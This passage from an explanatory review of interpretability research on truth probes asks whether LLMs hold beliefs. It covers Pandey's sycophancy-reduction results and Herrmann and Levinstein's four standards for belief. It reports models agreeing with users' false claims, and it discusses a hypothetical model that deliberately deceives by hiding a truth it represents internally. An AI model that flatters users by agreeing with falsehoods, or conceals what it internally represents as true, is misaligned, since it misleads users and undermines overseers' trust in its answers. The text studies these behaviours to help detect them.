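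Pandey also trained two models to be less sycophantic. Mistral 7B's rate of agreement with false claims fell from 28% to 2%, and Gemma-2 2B's fell from 52% to 28%. The AUROC of probes trained on users' claims and tested on plain statements changed by less than 0.026, compared with less than 0.002 after control training on neutral examples. The training therefore changed the models' behaviour a great deal but barely changed the signal that distinguishes true from false claims. Similarly, Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5% and left most of the shared heads in place.

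This is strong evidence against blind agreement as a general explanation, but weaker evidence about any particular answer, because the main measurements average over all prompts with a false claim, including those where the model didn't give in. Before its extra training, Mistral resisted 72% of the false claims, and these cases could produce most of the average signal. A more direct test would compare only the cases where a model agreed with a false claim and those where it agreed with a true one.

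The signal is also imperfect. Probes trained on users' claims had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on plain statements in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Despite the paper's title, Pandey uses "lying" to mean only a measurable difference between true and false assertions, and does not claim that the models know or intend anything.

### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work well on it. For example, economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive money, and money may not motivate it.

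Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, are more optimistic about inferring belief from behaviour. They infer a single degree of belief from a model's responses and find that, for highly capable models, it usefully predicts responses to new prompts. Behaviour, like a probe, may therefore be evidence of belief, and a probe that contradicts a model's answers may also contradict a belief that explains its behaviour well.

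A belief representation should be accurate about things the model can be expected to know. Truth probes clearly meet this standard on simple facts, such as the locations of cities, although on those facts truth coincides with other properties, such as common belief. Herrmann and Levinstein also ask for more than a good ranking. If the probe's output is meant as a degree of belief, it should do well on a measure such as the Brier score, and the Volvo probe would do badly because it gave a score of 0.08 to a correct answer.

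A more accurate probe isn't always a better measure of what a model believes. If a model falsely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect belief detector would report that belief and be wrong about the capital. But a probe trained on correct labels learns to use any information that points to the right answer. It could therefore be more accurate than the model's output partly because it fails to report the model's false beliefs.

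If a probe measures beliefs, its outputs should be coherent, meaning that they are roughly consistent, extend to logical combinations of sentences and don't change with rewording. Early classifiers failed on negation, but probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements handle it well, and some also handle pairs of statements joined by "and". Rewording can still change a probe's classification, as with Servedio and colleagues' sentence about Roquefort. Degrees of belief should also obey the laws of probability, so "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should never score higher than either half. A probe can classify such sentences correctly and still violate this rule.

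Coherence is also too weak to identify beliefs without the other standards. The beliefs of most people in the West are about as consistent as the truth, so a probe could pass a coherence test by tracking either.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Truth probes only partly meet this standard. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred well from numbers to translations, but other probes did much worse on counting, longer sums and exam questions. Herrmann and Levinstein count the different directions for affirmative and negated statements as weak evidence against uniformity. They add that the standard depends on the tools available. For instance, if more complex sentences needed a later layer and researchers could predict which one, the method would still be uniform.

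For a representation to count as a belief, the model should use it as one. Shifting activations along a truth direction changes a model's TRUE and FALSE answers, which is partial evidence that it does. But people use beliefs for much more than answering questions about them. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Pushing the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should change its advice from the umbrella to the newspaper. They note that no comprehensive tests of this kind exist, partly because nobody understands how a model works overall well enough to predict what effect each belief should have.

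This standard makes it hard to infer a hidden belief from a gap between probe and output. If a model's answers ignore the information that a probe finds, that information isn't functioning as a belief, at least for those answers. A model that deliberately deceives would meet the standard more easily, since it has to use the truth to avoid saying it. In the quirky models, Bob's rule for addition depends on the correct sum, so a model following the rule has a use for that sum. His rule for hemispheres depends only on longitude, yet the probe recovered the correct hemisphere at least as well. The model therefore seems to have represented the right answer even when it didn't need it, which is evidence of stored information but not of a belief that the model was hiding.
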